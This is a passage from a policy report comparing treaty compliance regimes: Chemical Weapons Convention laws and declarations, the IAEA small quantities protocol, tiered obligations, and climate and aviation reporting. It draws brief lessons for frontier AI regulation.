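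The number of states with complete laws has grown by only about two a year since 2013, when the current criteria came in and the total was 107. At that rate, the remaining 63 states would need more than 30 years. Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a joint statement by two non-governmental organisations, that the latest annual gain was only two states. Those two, the Philippines and Samoa, may not have passed new laws. The secretariat newly classed them as complete after considering their latest submissions and what it knew of their existing legal frameworks, so it may have learned more about laws they already had.

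All these numbers are based on self-reporting. In March 2025 the secretariat asked every member to update its status, and 136 replied. The states with no reported law, which the OPCW most needs to hear from, were less likely to reply. Only 9 of those 27 states did (33 per cent), compared with 127 of the other 166 (77 per cent).

When a state doesn't reply, the secretariat generally leaves its earlier status unchanged. At least seven states that the OPCW lists as complete last updated their entries between 2010 and 2015. Four of them (Niue, Kiribati, Comoros and Lesotho) did so before the current criteria existed. Equatorial Guinea, which last updated its entry in 2007, is listed as having draft legislation under development.

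States' replies can also be unreliable. In 2025 some states reported less complete laws than they had before. The secretariat attributed the differences partly to poor record-keeping, and a few states had complained of staff turnover and lost institutional knowledge. Some states may also have repealed laws. The secretariat contacted the states concerned to clarify their positions, and some then amended their answers. Since 2020 states have also been able to reply through an online platform that shows their earlier submissions, which makes contradictions easier to spot. In 2025, 40 per cent of replies came through the platform.

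It is safer to ask states for the text of the law than to have them tick a box, because a lawyer in The Hague can read a statute and check whether it contains a penalty. By mid-2025, 159 states had supplied the text of at least some of their measures.

### Annual declarations and what a nil adds

Passing a law is mostly a one-off task, but the convention also requires a declaration every year, which shows whether anyone is still doing the work. Within 90 days of the year's end, normally by 31 March, states must declare the past year's activities involving scheduled chemicals and update their lists of other chemical plants.

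According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 66 states with something to declare for 2025 met the deadline of 31 March 2026. Another six filed nil declarations, which formally report that there is nothing to declare. The figures for 2024 were similar at that year's deadline, at 69 and seven, and had risen to 90 and 11 by March 2026, a year later.

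The punctuality rate therefore depends on when someone calculates it. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) gives a rate of 83 per cent for 2024, counting only states that had filed by the end of May and treating a state as punctual if at least part of its declaration was on time. Including another ten months of late filings lowers the rate to 77 per cent.

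The delays also vary widely in length. Belgium's declaration for 2024 was one day late, and Kuwait's was 364 days late. Serbia's declaration, which covered a facility for Schedule 1 chemicals, came in July, nearly four months late. The OPCW asks states to give notice if they expect difficulty filing on time, but only Denmark did so for 2024.

A year after the 2024 deadline, 92 members had still filed no declarations. Most of them probably had nothing to declare. The convention requires declarations about relevant chemicals and facilities, and the OPCW confirms that nil declarations are voluntary. A country with no declarable activity can therefore file nothing for years and remain in full compliance, but the OPCW can't distinguish it from a country whose officials have never checked.

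In 2025 this ambiguity made extra work for the secretariat. Eight states that had declared activities for 2023 sent nothing for 2024, and the secretariat had to ask each one whether those activities were still declarable. If nil declarations had been compulsory, it would have known at once that all eight were overdue. A nil declaration also puts a government on record, so if inspectors later find a plant, they can show that the government made a false statement, whereas silence might have been an oversight.

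States can also enter a nil for part of a report. For 2024, Britain declared activities in several categories and entered a nil for plants making chemicals on the third schedule. The secretariat can tell from a nil, but not from a blank, that someone considered the category.

Filing a nil declaration takes little effort. Sudan filed one for 2024 in February 2025, five weeks early, during a civil war. But a nil declaration can prove little. In May 2025 the United States accused the Sudanese government of having used chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denied. The industrial declaration covers factories and trade in listed chemicals, so Sudan's nil could be accurate and still have no bearing on that accusation.

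Making nil returns compulsory would give dozens of small states a new way to be in breach, and the secretariat would spend time chasing forms from countries with no chemical industry. Some of the 18 states that had no reported law and ignored the questionnaire would probably ignore this duty too, so the remaining silences would be due to weak administration more often than to cheating. The change still looks worthwhile. The secretariat already sends every member a yearly reminder, and allowing a one-line reply would reduce the unexplained silences from 92 to a number it could follow up one by one.

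### Tests for a workable minimum

The convention's record suggests some tests for any duty that a drafter wants to put into a common minimum:

- The whole list should be short. With seven items, the secretariat can tell a government exactly which one is missing. With 70, a small justice ministry might not get to the end of the form.
- An outsider should be able to see whether the item is there. A National Authority either exists or doesn't. "A comprehensive control regime" is a matter of degree, and the secretariat has to keep a separate count of states that have it only in part.
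- Reporting should be cheap even for the weakest signatory. All but one of the members have managed to name an office, and all but Tonga had made their initial declaration on industry by May 2025. Far fewer have managed to pass a full law.
- The checker should be able to do something with the answer. The name of an office gives the secretariat someone to write to, and a copy of a statute gives it something to review.

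The short release report that California requires from every frontier AI developer passes all of these tests except usefulness, because it does not have to mention danger. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is more useful, because outsiders can read the framework and hold the company to it.

The tests can also conflict. The duties that are easiest to see and report tend to be producing documents and appointing people, which a government can do without changing anything else. Being easy to check is a poor reason to include a duty in the minimum if the check shows only that a document exists.

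### A law that nobody applies

Suppose a country passes a model statute containing all seven measures. After reading the text, the OPCW lists the country as complete. But the ministry never issues the detailed regulations, nobody gives customs officers the list of chemicals, and the one official who understood the system changes jobs. When a tanker of a scheduled chemical arrives from abroad, no one records it, and the OPCW's table still lists the country as complete.

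The published figures contain many signs that this problem is real, though they don't identify a particular country that has it. Several states have told the OPCW that they lack a full picture of their own laws on chemical weapons, often because ministries don't tell the National Authority about changes. An office that doesn't know the law it is responsible for is unlikely to be applying it.

National laws can also become outdated. In 2019 the members added new nerve agents to the first schedule, including the Novichok type used in the English city of Salisbury the year before, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW had records of only 82 states putting it into national law. At least 48 of the 130 "complete" states were therefore not known to have updated their lists, though some may have done so without reporting it. A statute that refers to the convention's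 list can pick up changes automatically, while one that copies the list into an annex needs an amendment every time.

Trade offers a stronger test, because the exporting and importing countries both report the same shipment. For 2023 the OPCW compared 807 transfers of chemicals on the second and third schedules that were large enough to need declaring. The two sides' reports disagreed in 567 cases, or 70 per cent, involving 89 states. A mismatch doesn't prove a breach, because a shipment can leave in December and arrive in January, or two customs services can classify a mixture differently. Still, a 70 per cent mismatch rate is hard to reconcile with 133 or 134 states having full reporting rules that work. Reports matched far more often for chemicals on the first schedule, which few countries trade and whose transfers must be notified in advance. Both sides notified and declared 28 of the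 29 transfers, and only the receiving state reported the other.

Inspectors find similar faults at industrial plants. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 200 inspections, and after 108 of them it recommended that the state put more information in its declarations. Three times, a mistake in a declaration sent inspectors to a plant that wasn't subject to inspection. The OPCW recorded no "uncertainties" in any of the 200, so these look like administrative failures rather than attempts to hide a weapons programme.

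Conversely, OPCW records listed no implementing law for Kenya in July 2025, yet Kenya filed its annual declarations for both 2024 and 2025 on time. Ranking countries by their statutes would place Kenya below a country with a perfect law and no staff to carry it out, although Kenya plainly gives the checker more information.

Walsh and colleagues say that national implementation is "not a one-time exercise", and a minimum can reflect this by including at least one item that only a functioning office could produce. The simplest would be a compulsory annual declaration, even when there is nothing to declare. A government could also report how many import permits it issued in the past year, or when it last updated its list of chemicals. An official could make those answers up, but the permit figures could at least be checked against what other countries say they shipped.

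## Setting lighter obligations for some signatories

A minimum that suits a state with no chemical plants is too light for a state with hundreds. Drafters can add duties to the minimum, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its additional measures. They can also start from the full set of duties and suspend some for signatories that seem to pose little risk, which is how nuclear safeguards work for most small countries.

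The drafters have to choose what qualifies a signatory for the lighter tier, such as its size, what it owns or what it does. They must decide which duties a signatory in that tier may skip and who judges whether it qualifies. They also need a rule for moving a signatory out of the tier when its circumstances change. A bad exit rule can go unnoticed for decades because it does no harm until a signatory outgrows the tier.

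### The original small quantities protocol

The IAEA drew up its model for comprehensive safeguards agreements in the early 1970s, mainly with industrial countries in mind. But many NPT members had no reactor and little nuclear material beyond items such as the depleted uranium hospitals use as radiation shielding. In 1974 the IAEA standardised the small quantities protocol for these states.

A state could have the protocol if it held no nuclear material in a "facility", such as a reactor or fuel plant, and its total holdings were small. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024) traces the size test to paragraph 37 of the IAEA's model agreement. The limits are one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, 10 tonnes of natural uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent,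 the amount counted towards the kilogram is its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. At 4 per cent, a typical level for power-station fuel, each kilogram counts as 0.008 kilograms, so a state could hold up to 125 kilograms of it.

These limits are stricter for some materials than for others. The plutonium limit is far below eight kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly the amount at which one bomb becomes possible. For natural uranium, the limit equals the IAEA's figure of ten tonnes. But a state would need a reactor or an enrichment plant to turn that uranium into weapons material, and putting the uranium into either would end the state's eligibility.

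A state with the protocol still promised to keep all its nuclear material in peaceful use and still had to report imports and exports. But the original text suspended both the initial report, in which a state lists all its nuclear material, and the IAEA's right to verify anything in the country. The IAEA therefore let a state into the tier because the state said it had very little material, and then had no right to check whether that was true.

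The rule for leaving the small quantities protocol also relied on the state, which had to warn the IAEA before its holdings passed the limits or six months before nuclear material arrived at a facility, whichever came first. This deadline was normal in 1974, when states under full safeguards could also wait until about six months before material arrived to submit a new plant's design. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA's Board asked those states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, but the small quantities protocol kept the old deadline for another 13 years.

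### The 2005 revision

In September 2005 the Board decided that the original protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system, and it approved a new text:

| | Original text (1974) | Revised text (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | States under the limits with no nuclear material in a facility | States under the limits with no facility, built or planned |
| Initial report on nuclear material | Suspended | Required |
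| IAEA's right to verify in the country | Suspended | Restored |
| What ends the lighter terms | Passing the limits, or nuclear material in a facility | Passing the limits, or a decision to build a facility |
| Notice of a new facility | Six months before nuclear material arrives | When the state decides to build |

The revised text still exempts a state that has it from most of the detailed accounting reports and routine inspections, but the state must claim eligibility in writing, and the IAEA can test that claim.

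The Board could stop offering the original protocol, but it could change agreements already in force only if each state accepted the change in an exchange of letters. The IAEA offered help and reminders, and eventually stopped drawing any annual conclusion about states that kept the original protocol. It applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and could draw conclusions for 175 of them. The other 15 all had the original protocol.

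Hiroshima Prefecture (2026), in its yearly survey of nuclear policy, counts 14 because it includes only states without an additional protocol. The fifteenth state, Kyrgyzstan, had one in force. This gave the IAEA extra rights to look for undeclared activities there, while the older protocol still excused Kyrgyzstan from listing the material it knew it had. Kyrgyzstan amended the older protocol in 2025.

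The number had fallen to 13 by mid-2025 and to 11 by the start of 2026: Barbados, Bhutan, Dominica, Guyana, Kiribati, Myanmar, Nepal, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Trinidad and Tobago, and Yemen. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026) lists 13 for the same date because it adds the Cook Islands and Niue, which the IAEA doesn't count separately. New Zealand's safeguards agreement covers both, but its 2014 protocol amendment applied only to New Zealand itself. The original terms therefore still apply in the Cook Islands and Niue, which have fewer than 20,000 people combined.

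Withholding the annual conclusion may have helped. Four states amended their protocols during 2025, and at that rate no state would still use the old text in about three years. But the remaining states have had two decades to make the change, which takes only a letter, and the IAEA imposes no penalty on those that don't. In June 2026 the European Union was still urging them to update their protocols or give them up.

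More than half of the states without nuclear weapons are in the lighter tier. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counted 101 of 188 with a small quantities protocol in operation at the end of 2025, including 88 with the revised text. The arrangement seems sensible for most of these countries, since sending inspectors every year to a country with no reactor would use up time that the IAEA needs elsewhere.

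### Saudi Arabia's research reactor

The IAEA Board approved Saudi Arabia's agreement with the original text in June 2005, three months before that text was replaced with a revised version. The United States, the European Union and Australia had asked Saudi Arabia to accept inspections anyway, and it replied that it would if other states with the same protocol did. It had a reasonable case for equal treatment, but as a result one of the world's largest oil exporters got the same exemptions as Kiribati. The agreement entered into force in 2009 with the old text unchanged.

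In November 2018 Saudi Arabia began building a small research reactor in Riyadh. Earlier that year Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had said his country would acquire nuclear weapons if Iran did. Satellite photographs published in 2019 showed the reactor at an advanced stage. The IAEA had no right under the protocol to inspect the site. Saudi Arabia was not breaking any rule, because the protocol required notice six months before nuclear material arrived, and no fuel was due.

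Saudi Arabia announced in 2023 that it would rescind the protocol, and did so in 2024. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, the Saudi energy minister told the IAEA's General Conference in September 2025 that the full safeguards agreement had been in operation since early that year. Under the revised text, the lighter terms would have lapsed when the government decided to build the reactor, in 2018 at the latest. The weaker exit rule therefore gave Saudi Arabia about six extra years under the lighter terms.

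The delay probably did little physical harm. A reactor of about 30 kilowatts would make roughly ten grams of plutonium a year, so accumulating eight kilograms would take centuries. But the original exit rule would also have applied to a large reactor or an enrichment plant. A state could have spent years building either one and told the IAEA only six months before the first uranium arrived.

Bolivia, which is building a research reactor, also rescinded its small quantities protocol in 2024. A state that leaves the lightest tier doesn't automatically enter the heaviest, though, because the NPT does not require an additional protocol. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, 64 states without nuclear weapons have nuclear facilities. Ten of them, including Saudi Arabia, Iran, Egypt and Brazil, have no additional protocol in force. These countries can largely choose their own tier.

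Exporters can narrow that choice by refusing to sell. In 1974 India carried out a nuclear test with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. The test helped prompt the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 48 countries now coordinate their rules on nuclear exports. In 2011, after a long American campaign, the group made more intrusive safeguards a condition for buying the most sensitive technology, such as enrichment equipment. The condition applies only to states that want this technology, and they must meet it before they can buy.

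But the group's guidelines are voluntary, and the seller decides whether to insist. In July 2026 the American and Saudi governments signed a nuclear deal under which Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium up to 20 per cent without an additional protocol. The Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026) criticises the agreement for limiting its extra safeguards to declared facilities where the two countries cooperate. The association campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, but its criticism is reasonable. The main purpose of an additional protocol is to find undeclared facilities, and extra checks at declared ones would do little to help.

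### Chemical thresholds

The Chemical Weapons Convention mostly assigns its tiers to chemicals and plants instead of countries. Its first schedule lists chemicals that have been used as weapons, or easily could be, and have few peaceful uses. The second covers chemicals with some commercial use, including ingredients for weapons, and the third covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. A final group covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

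The convention's Verification Annex sets the amounts, per year, above which a state must declare a plant and the OPCW may routinely inspect it:

| Type of chemical | Declare above | Open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | Any amount for defence research, otherwise 100 grams | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2: the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
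| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: ingredients | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The thresholds for the second schedule apply to plants that make, process or consume a chemical, while those for the third apply only to plants that make it. No state may hold more than one tonne of first-schedule chemicals in total, whatever its purpose.

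This design avoids several problems of the nuclear protocol. Nobody has to decide whether a country as a whole is small or harmless. If a country with no chemical industry opens a phosgene plant that makes 50 tonnes a year, it has to declare the plant, but its other obligations don't change. If output grows to 250 tonnes, the plant becomes open to routine inspection without any exchange of letters.

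A state must also declare a plant working with a second-schedule chemical if the plant passed the threshold in any of the past three years, or if its operator expects to pass it in the next year. A company therefore can't avoid declaration by cutting production for a single year, and the OPCW learns of planned growth before it happens. For a new facility making first-schedule chemicals, the state must send details at least 180 days before operations begin. The notice period in the original small quantities protocol is about as long, but without that notice a state under the protocol would have been completely exempt, whereas the chemical ban and the general right to request an inspection apply throughout.

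Even so, some activity will fall below any threshold. Thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes, is on the second schedule because it is also used to make mustard gas. A plant that consumes just under a tonne of it a year needs no declaration, and one that consumes nine tonnes must be declared but gets no routine inspections. Either quantity would be militarily useful. The drafters accepted this because far lower thresholds would have covered a great many ordinary firms, and inspectors would have spent their time on sites such as dye works.

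The gap is tolerable because the convention lightens only the routine checks below the thresholds. Making even one kilogram of mustard gas as a weapon is still a breach, and another member can request a challenge inspection at an undeclared plant. By contrast, the original small quantities protocol removed both routine and exceptional checks.

The operator's own records determine whether a plant has passed a threshold, so a dishonest firm could understate its output. Trade reports from other countries can help the OPCW notice this, at least when the plant buys its ingredients abroad.

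### Why nuclear-weapon states get lighter checks

The tiers for small countries and small plants set lighter duties for signatories with less capability, but the NPT also has a tier that does this for signatories with more. The treaty does not require its five members with nuclear weapons (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) to accept safeguards. Each has instead made a voluntary offer agreement, under which it lists certain civilian facilities and the IAEA may choose some of them to inspect.

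These safeguards are limited, as the IAEA's annual finding shows. For 2024, the agency concluded that nuclear material in "selected facilities" in the five countries had remained in peaceful activities or that the countries had withdrawn it from safeguards as their agreements allow. A nuclear-weapon state can remove material from its list and use it as it likes, while a state without nuclear weapons can't take material out of safeguards to build a bomb. All five have also accepted limited versions of the additional protocol.

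This is because safeguards exist to detect a state turning civilian nuclear material into weapons, and the NPT forbids only states without nuclear weapons from doing that. The United States could have moved a tonne of civilian plutonium to its weapons laboratories without breaching the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons. Full inspections in the five countries would have been very expensive, and none of the five had made the commitment that the inspections were meant to verify.

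The voluntary offers were a response to a commercial complaint. While governments were negotiating the NPT in the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries worried that inspections would interrupt their plants and expose trade secrets, while their American and British competitors would face neither problem. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer, and the other three nuclear-weapon states under the treaty followed in later decades. The offers made the burden look more equal, but the IAEA has only ever had the money to inspect a fraction of the facilities offered.

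States without nuclear weapons still dispute whether the bargain is fair. The five nuclear-weapon states face lighter checks because the treaty restricts them less, which is not evidence that their facilities are safe to leave unchecked. A standard that bound its strongest signatories to the same ban as everyone else could not be verified with such light checks on them. The Chemical Weapons Convention applied the same ban to all its members, and it gave the states that declared weapons the heaviest duties, including accepting inspectors on site while they destroyed their stockpiles.

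India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so none of its tiers applies to them. They have item-specific agreements, which cover only named facilities, material or equipment, often because a foreign supplier required safeguards. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that those items had remained in peaceful activities, but it had no mandate to assess the rest of each country's nuclear programme. This may be adequate for a supplier that wants to know what happens to its own reactor, but it gives little assurance about a country that can build a second reactor itself.

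The entry rule for nuclear-weapon states is unusually firm. The NPT reserves the status for countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so nobody has to apply for it, and India could not claim it after its 1974 test. The fixed date prevents states from earning lighter treatment under the treaty by building weapons. But the treaty has no rule for leaving this tier, only a general promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and the members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

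### Faults to look for in a lighter tier

The most common fault is letting a signatory certify its own eligibility. This is hard to avoid entirely because signatories usually know the most about themselves, as AI developers do about their training computation. The checker can at least ask for a full report on entry and keep the right to test it. The IAEA regained both in 2005. One report from each small state takes little work compared with annual inspections and, like a nil declaration, puts the state on record.

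The events that end a signatory's lighter obligations often come too late. A rule triggered by the arrival of nuclear fuel gives the checker only months to prepare for a plant that took years to build. A government decides to build much earlier, but it can claim for a long time that it hasn't decided. Outsiders could more easily date the signing of a construction contract, the issuing of a licence or the start of construction. Annual tests also cause delays. Under California's revenue test, an AI developer that passes $500 million in February keeps the lighter duties until the following January.

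An early trigger also has to remain binding when a signatory disputes it. Iran has stopped applying the IAEA's rule that a state must report a new nuclear plant when it decides to build one, and argues for the older, later deadline. The IAEA's Board said in June 2025 that this "obstructs the Agency's visibility" of relevant activities, according to Hiroshima Prefecture. Because the rule is in a technical arrangement attached to Iran's safeguards agreement, and not in the agreement itself, it was easier for Iran to claim that it could suspend the rule on its own. Drafters who care about an exit trigger would do better to put it in the main text.

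Lighter terms can also outlast the reason for them. The original small quantities protocol had no end date, so a state could keep it by doing nothing, and correcting the text meant persuading governments one at a time. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for changing its schedules, so the addition of the Novichok agents took effect for every member within months. If lighter terms expired every five years unless the signatory confirmed its eligibility, outdated terms would also end without separate negotiations, but some small states would miss the deadline and have duties they couldn't meet.

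This still matters in Myanmar, whose military government signed an agreement with Russia in March 2025 on building a small nuclear power plant. Myanmar has signed an additional protocol but not brought it into force, and at the start of 2026 it still had the original small quantities protocol. If construction goes ahead on those terms, Myanmar will not have to notify the IAEA until six months before nuclear material reaches the plant.

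## Choosing between a common minimum and tiers

A lighter tier can go wrong in many ways, so drafters might prefer not to have one. The IAEA's Board had that choice before it revised the small quantities protocol. UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025), an article from the UN's disarmament research institute, recounts that Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, gave the Board the option of ending the protocol or tightening its terms. The agency preferred to end it, because it could then treat all states with comprehensive safeguards agreements equally, but the Board chose to tighten it.

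### The case for one minimum

UNIDIR's article proposes the rejected option for the Middle East, where 11 countries have the protocol. All 11 would give up the protocol, and every state in the region without a comprehensive safeguards agreement, including Israel, would conclude one. Inspectors could then routinely visit any of these countries, and each government would know that its neighbours had accepted the same checks. The article argues that this would build confidence in a region with a history of secret weapons programmes and little trust.

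The plan would be expensive for the smallest states. The Comoros would need a safeguards authority and trained staff to account for hardly any nuclear material. The article suggests that richer countries in the region could set up a fund to help. The proposed minimum also leaves out the additional protocol, so it would do little to help inspectors find secret sites.

Another argument for a common minimum is that it leaves no country with lighter rules for an activity to move to. Rich countries had to stop making almost all CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer, by 1996. Developing countries could legally make them until 2010, and smugglers took advantage of the difference. But equal rules don't fully solve this if countries enforce them unequally. Airlines everywhere are subject to the same international safety standards, but an airline may fly aircraft registered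 abroad, and the two countries can agree to transfer responsibility for checking them. According to the International Civil Aviation Organization's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, most states that have accepted this arrangement lack adequate laws or agreements for it. It can then be unclear which country is responsible for an aircraft's safety.

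Size is also a poor predictor of danger. Aum Shinrikyo, which was not a state, made sarin, and DeepSeek-V3 was trained with far less computing power than California's threshold. With a minimum that covers everyone, drafters don't have to guess which feature of a signatory makes it dangerous.

A single rule is not necessarily easier to judge than a tiered one, because that depends more on the rule's length than on whether it is the same for everyone. ICAO's auditors, for example, have used a list of 790 questions to test states against one common standard.

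### The case for tiers

In climate treaties, the usual argument for tiers is the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, all states share the duty to deal with a problem, but how much each must do depends on how much it contributed to the problem and on its means.

There is also a practical argument. The UN climate secretariat's report *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) records one group's complaint that the agreement's reporting tools suit larger or higher-emitting countries better than small islands. Adapting a tiny economy's data to these tools takes time from officials who are already overstretched. The OPCW split its list of required laws for much the same reason.

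Supporters also defend tiers as a way to send scarce inspectors where the risk is greatest, but a checker can do this without changing anyone's duties. ICAO applies the same standards to all its members and decides whom to audit partly by their past results and the amount of flying they oversee. A shortage of inspectors is a good reason to inspect some signatories more than others, but a weaker reason to give them different rules.

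The remaining argument is that more states will join if the reluctant ones can have easier terms.

### Strict terms and wide membership

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for only 37 countries, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when it found compliance too costly. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has 195 signatories, which choose their own targets and are not legally bound to meet them. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, describes Kyoto as narrow but deep and Paris as broad but shallow, and warns that two agreements are too few to learn much from. Even modest terms don't keep every country in, since the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

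Suppose ten states each create 10 units of risk, 100 in total. A mild rule would cut the risk a member creates by 40 per cent, and a strict rule would cut it by 80 per cent.

| Rule | Who joins | Members' remaining risk | Non-members' risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | All ten | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Strict | Four | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Strict | Six | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| Tiered | Four on strict terms, six on mild | 44 | 0 | 44 |

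The strict rule does worse than the mild one if only four members stay and better if six do. The tiered rule does better than both the mild rule and the four-member strict rule. Harstad likewise suggests that eager countries could contribute more and reluctant ones less. But the tiered result depends on the four strict members staying in the strict tier. If two of them move to the mild tier, the total rises to 52, and if all four do, it returns to 60.

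Which states leave also matters. Suppose instead that one state creates 55 units of risk and the other nine create 5 each. If the nine accept the strict rule and the large state refuses, the total is 64 units, which is worse than the 60 that would remain if all ten accepted the mild rule. Having nine of the ten states as members would look like a success, even though the agreement would leave out the state that creates most of the risk.

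Harstad also models how large an agreement can grow when all countries are alike. Each country benefits from the others' efforts and bears the burden of its own. Negotiators give each other's interests a weight *w*, which is 1 in a fully ambitious agreement. A country does better inside the agreement than outside only if the number of members, *m*, is no more than 1 + 2/*w*. A fully ambitious agreement can therefore have up to three members, and one with a *w* of 0.1 can have up to 21.

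In this model each member's effort is proportional to *w*(*m* − 1), which is 2 in both cases. Each of the 21 countries in the modest agreement contributes as much as each of the three in the ambitious one, because its effort benefits many more partners. Adding members cannot make up for a lower *w* once every country has joined. If only ten countries exist and *w* falls to 0.05, each contributes 0.45. Their total is 4.5, less than the 6 that the three ambitious countries would provide.

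Some political scientists have concluded that agreements should start with a few committed members. In a model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, states vote on a single limit for everyone, such as how much pollution each may release. If 11 states vote by simple majority, the sixth strictest state's preferred limit wins. If only the five strictest are admitted, the third strictest state's preferred limit wins, so the limit is tighter. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) shows that this result depends on every state having the same limit. When each state can have its own, admitting a reluctant state doesn't force the others to relax theirs, so the trade-off between broad membership and strict limits disappears.

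That supports tiers for duties that can be measured in amounts, such as emissions cuts. A ban, such as one on nuclear weapons, has to be the same for every signatory. When the central duty is a ban, tiers fit better in the deadlines, the help signatories receive and the proof they must give.

There is some evidence on which treaty features affect membership. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, compared 211 global environmental treaties. Treaties with specific obligations attracted 30 per cent fewer ratifications than otherwise similar treaties without such obligations. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Treaties that promised assistance to developing countries attracted 648 per cent more ratifications, or about seven and a half times as many.

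The last figure is probably too high, because treaties that promise such assistance tend to be large UN agreements that would attract many members anyway. The monitoring result also needs caution, because Bernauer and colleagues could record only whether a treaty had monitoring provisions, and they suspect that many had little force. Still, the study suggests that drafters who want more members should first consider paying for compliance.

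### Montreal, Paris and aviation

Three international agreements accommodate differences between states in different ways:

| | Montreal Protocol, for CFCs | Paris transparency rules | International civil aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common duty | Stop making and using them | Report on emissions and climate policy | Meet one set of safety standards |
| What may differ | The deadline and who pays | How full a developing country's report is | Any standard that a state says it does not follow |
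| Who decides | The members jointly, in the treaty | The country itself | The country itself, though auditors check its system |
| When the difference ends | On a fixed date | When the country estimates it will be ready | When the state changes its rules |

When the Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, it had only 29 member states plus the European Community, but Gilligan notes that they accounted for 82 per cent of the world's CFC consumption. China and India joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Developing countries that used little of the restricted chemicals also got about ten more years to comply. Every UN member has since joined.

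The grace period and the fund don't fully explain the protocol's success, because it also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. But the shared end date proved useful. Between about 2013 and 2017, atmospheric scientists detected new emissions of one CFC that countries' own reports had not revealed, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Because China's grace period had ended in 2010, nobody could argue that new production there was legal.

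The Paris Agreement lets each developing country decide whether it needs flexibility in reporting, such as covering three greenhouse gases instead of seven. The country must say which rule it is relaxing, explain what capacity it lacks and estimate when its reporting will improve, but reviewers may not question whether it lacks that capacity. The least developed countries and small island states may file reports at their discretion.

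The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. Green Network Asia's *Countries Submit the First Biennial Transparency Report for Climate Transparency* reports that around 90 countries filed on time. Pingault and Martius (2025), in *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*, counted 105 parties that had filed by 27 February 2025, including the EU and its members. The 90 parties that had not filed by then all belonged to the group the climate convention treats as developing, which has about 150 members. By 5 June 2026, according to the UNFCCC report, 91 developing countries had filed.

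About 60 had therefore still not filed, 17 months after the deadline. Most were probably within their rights. Some 75 least developed countries and small island states belong to the agreement, and only 27 of them had filed. Outsiders can't tell whether one of the remaining 48 or so is struggling to write a report or has chosen not to. The missing reports matter less for measuring the world's emissions than their number suggests, because the first hundred or so covered about 75 per cent of 2020 emissions, according to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025). UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for the next round, so some countries will owe a second report before they have filed their first.

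Countries that file reports face questions from their peers. UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026) describes a session in June at which 37 countries, including China, presented their first reports. Other governments had sent them 148 questions. The most generous exemption in the system lets some countries choose not to file, and those that don't file also avoid these questions, which are the mildest form of scrutiny.

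International aviation has no lighter tier for small or poor states. A state that doesn't follow an international standard must notify ICAO of the difference, so that others know what to expect. But ICAO found that only a little over 60 per cent of audited states had an effective system for identifying and reporting differences, and that 80 per cent had trouble publishing the significant ones in the official guide that pilots and airlines use.

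ICAO also audits its members. A state's score is the number of questions it answers satisfactorily divided by the number that apply to it. A country that builds no aircraft skips the questions about aircraft design, so the score adjusts to its circumstances without placing it in a category. Anyone can look up and compare countries' scores in *Safety Audit Results* on ICAO's website. ICAO announced in July 2026 that the world average was 69 per cent in 2025. Among the 159 states with comparable records, the average rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent in 2024.

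Small and poorer countries can do well under this system. Fiji, which has fewer than a million people, scored 76.25 per cent, according to FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* (2026). Nigeria's score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent in April 2026, as Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports. But by the end of 2024 ICAO had never audited six of its 193 members, among them Kiribati, Tuvalu and Somalia, so the evidence that a common standard works leaves out the states it is most likely to overburden.

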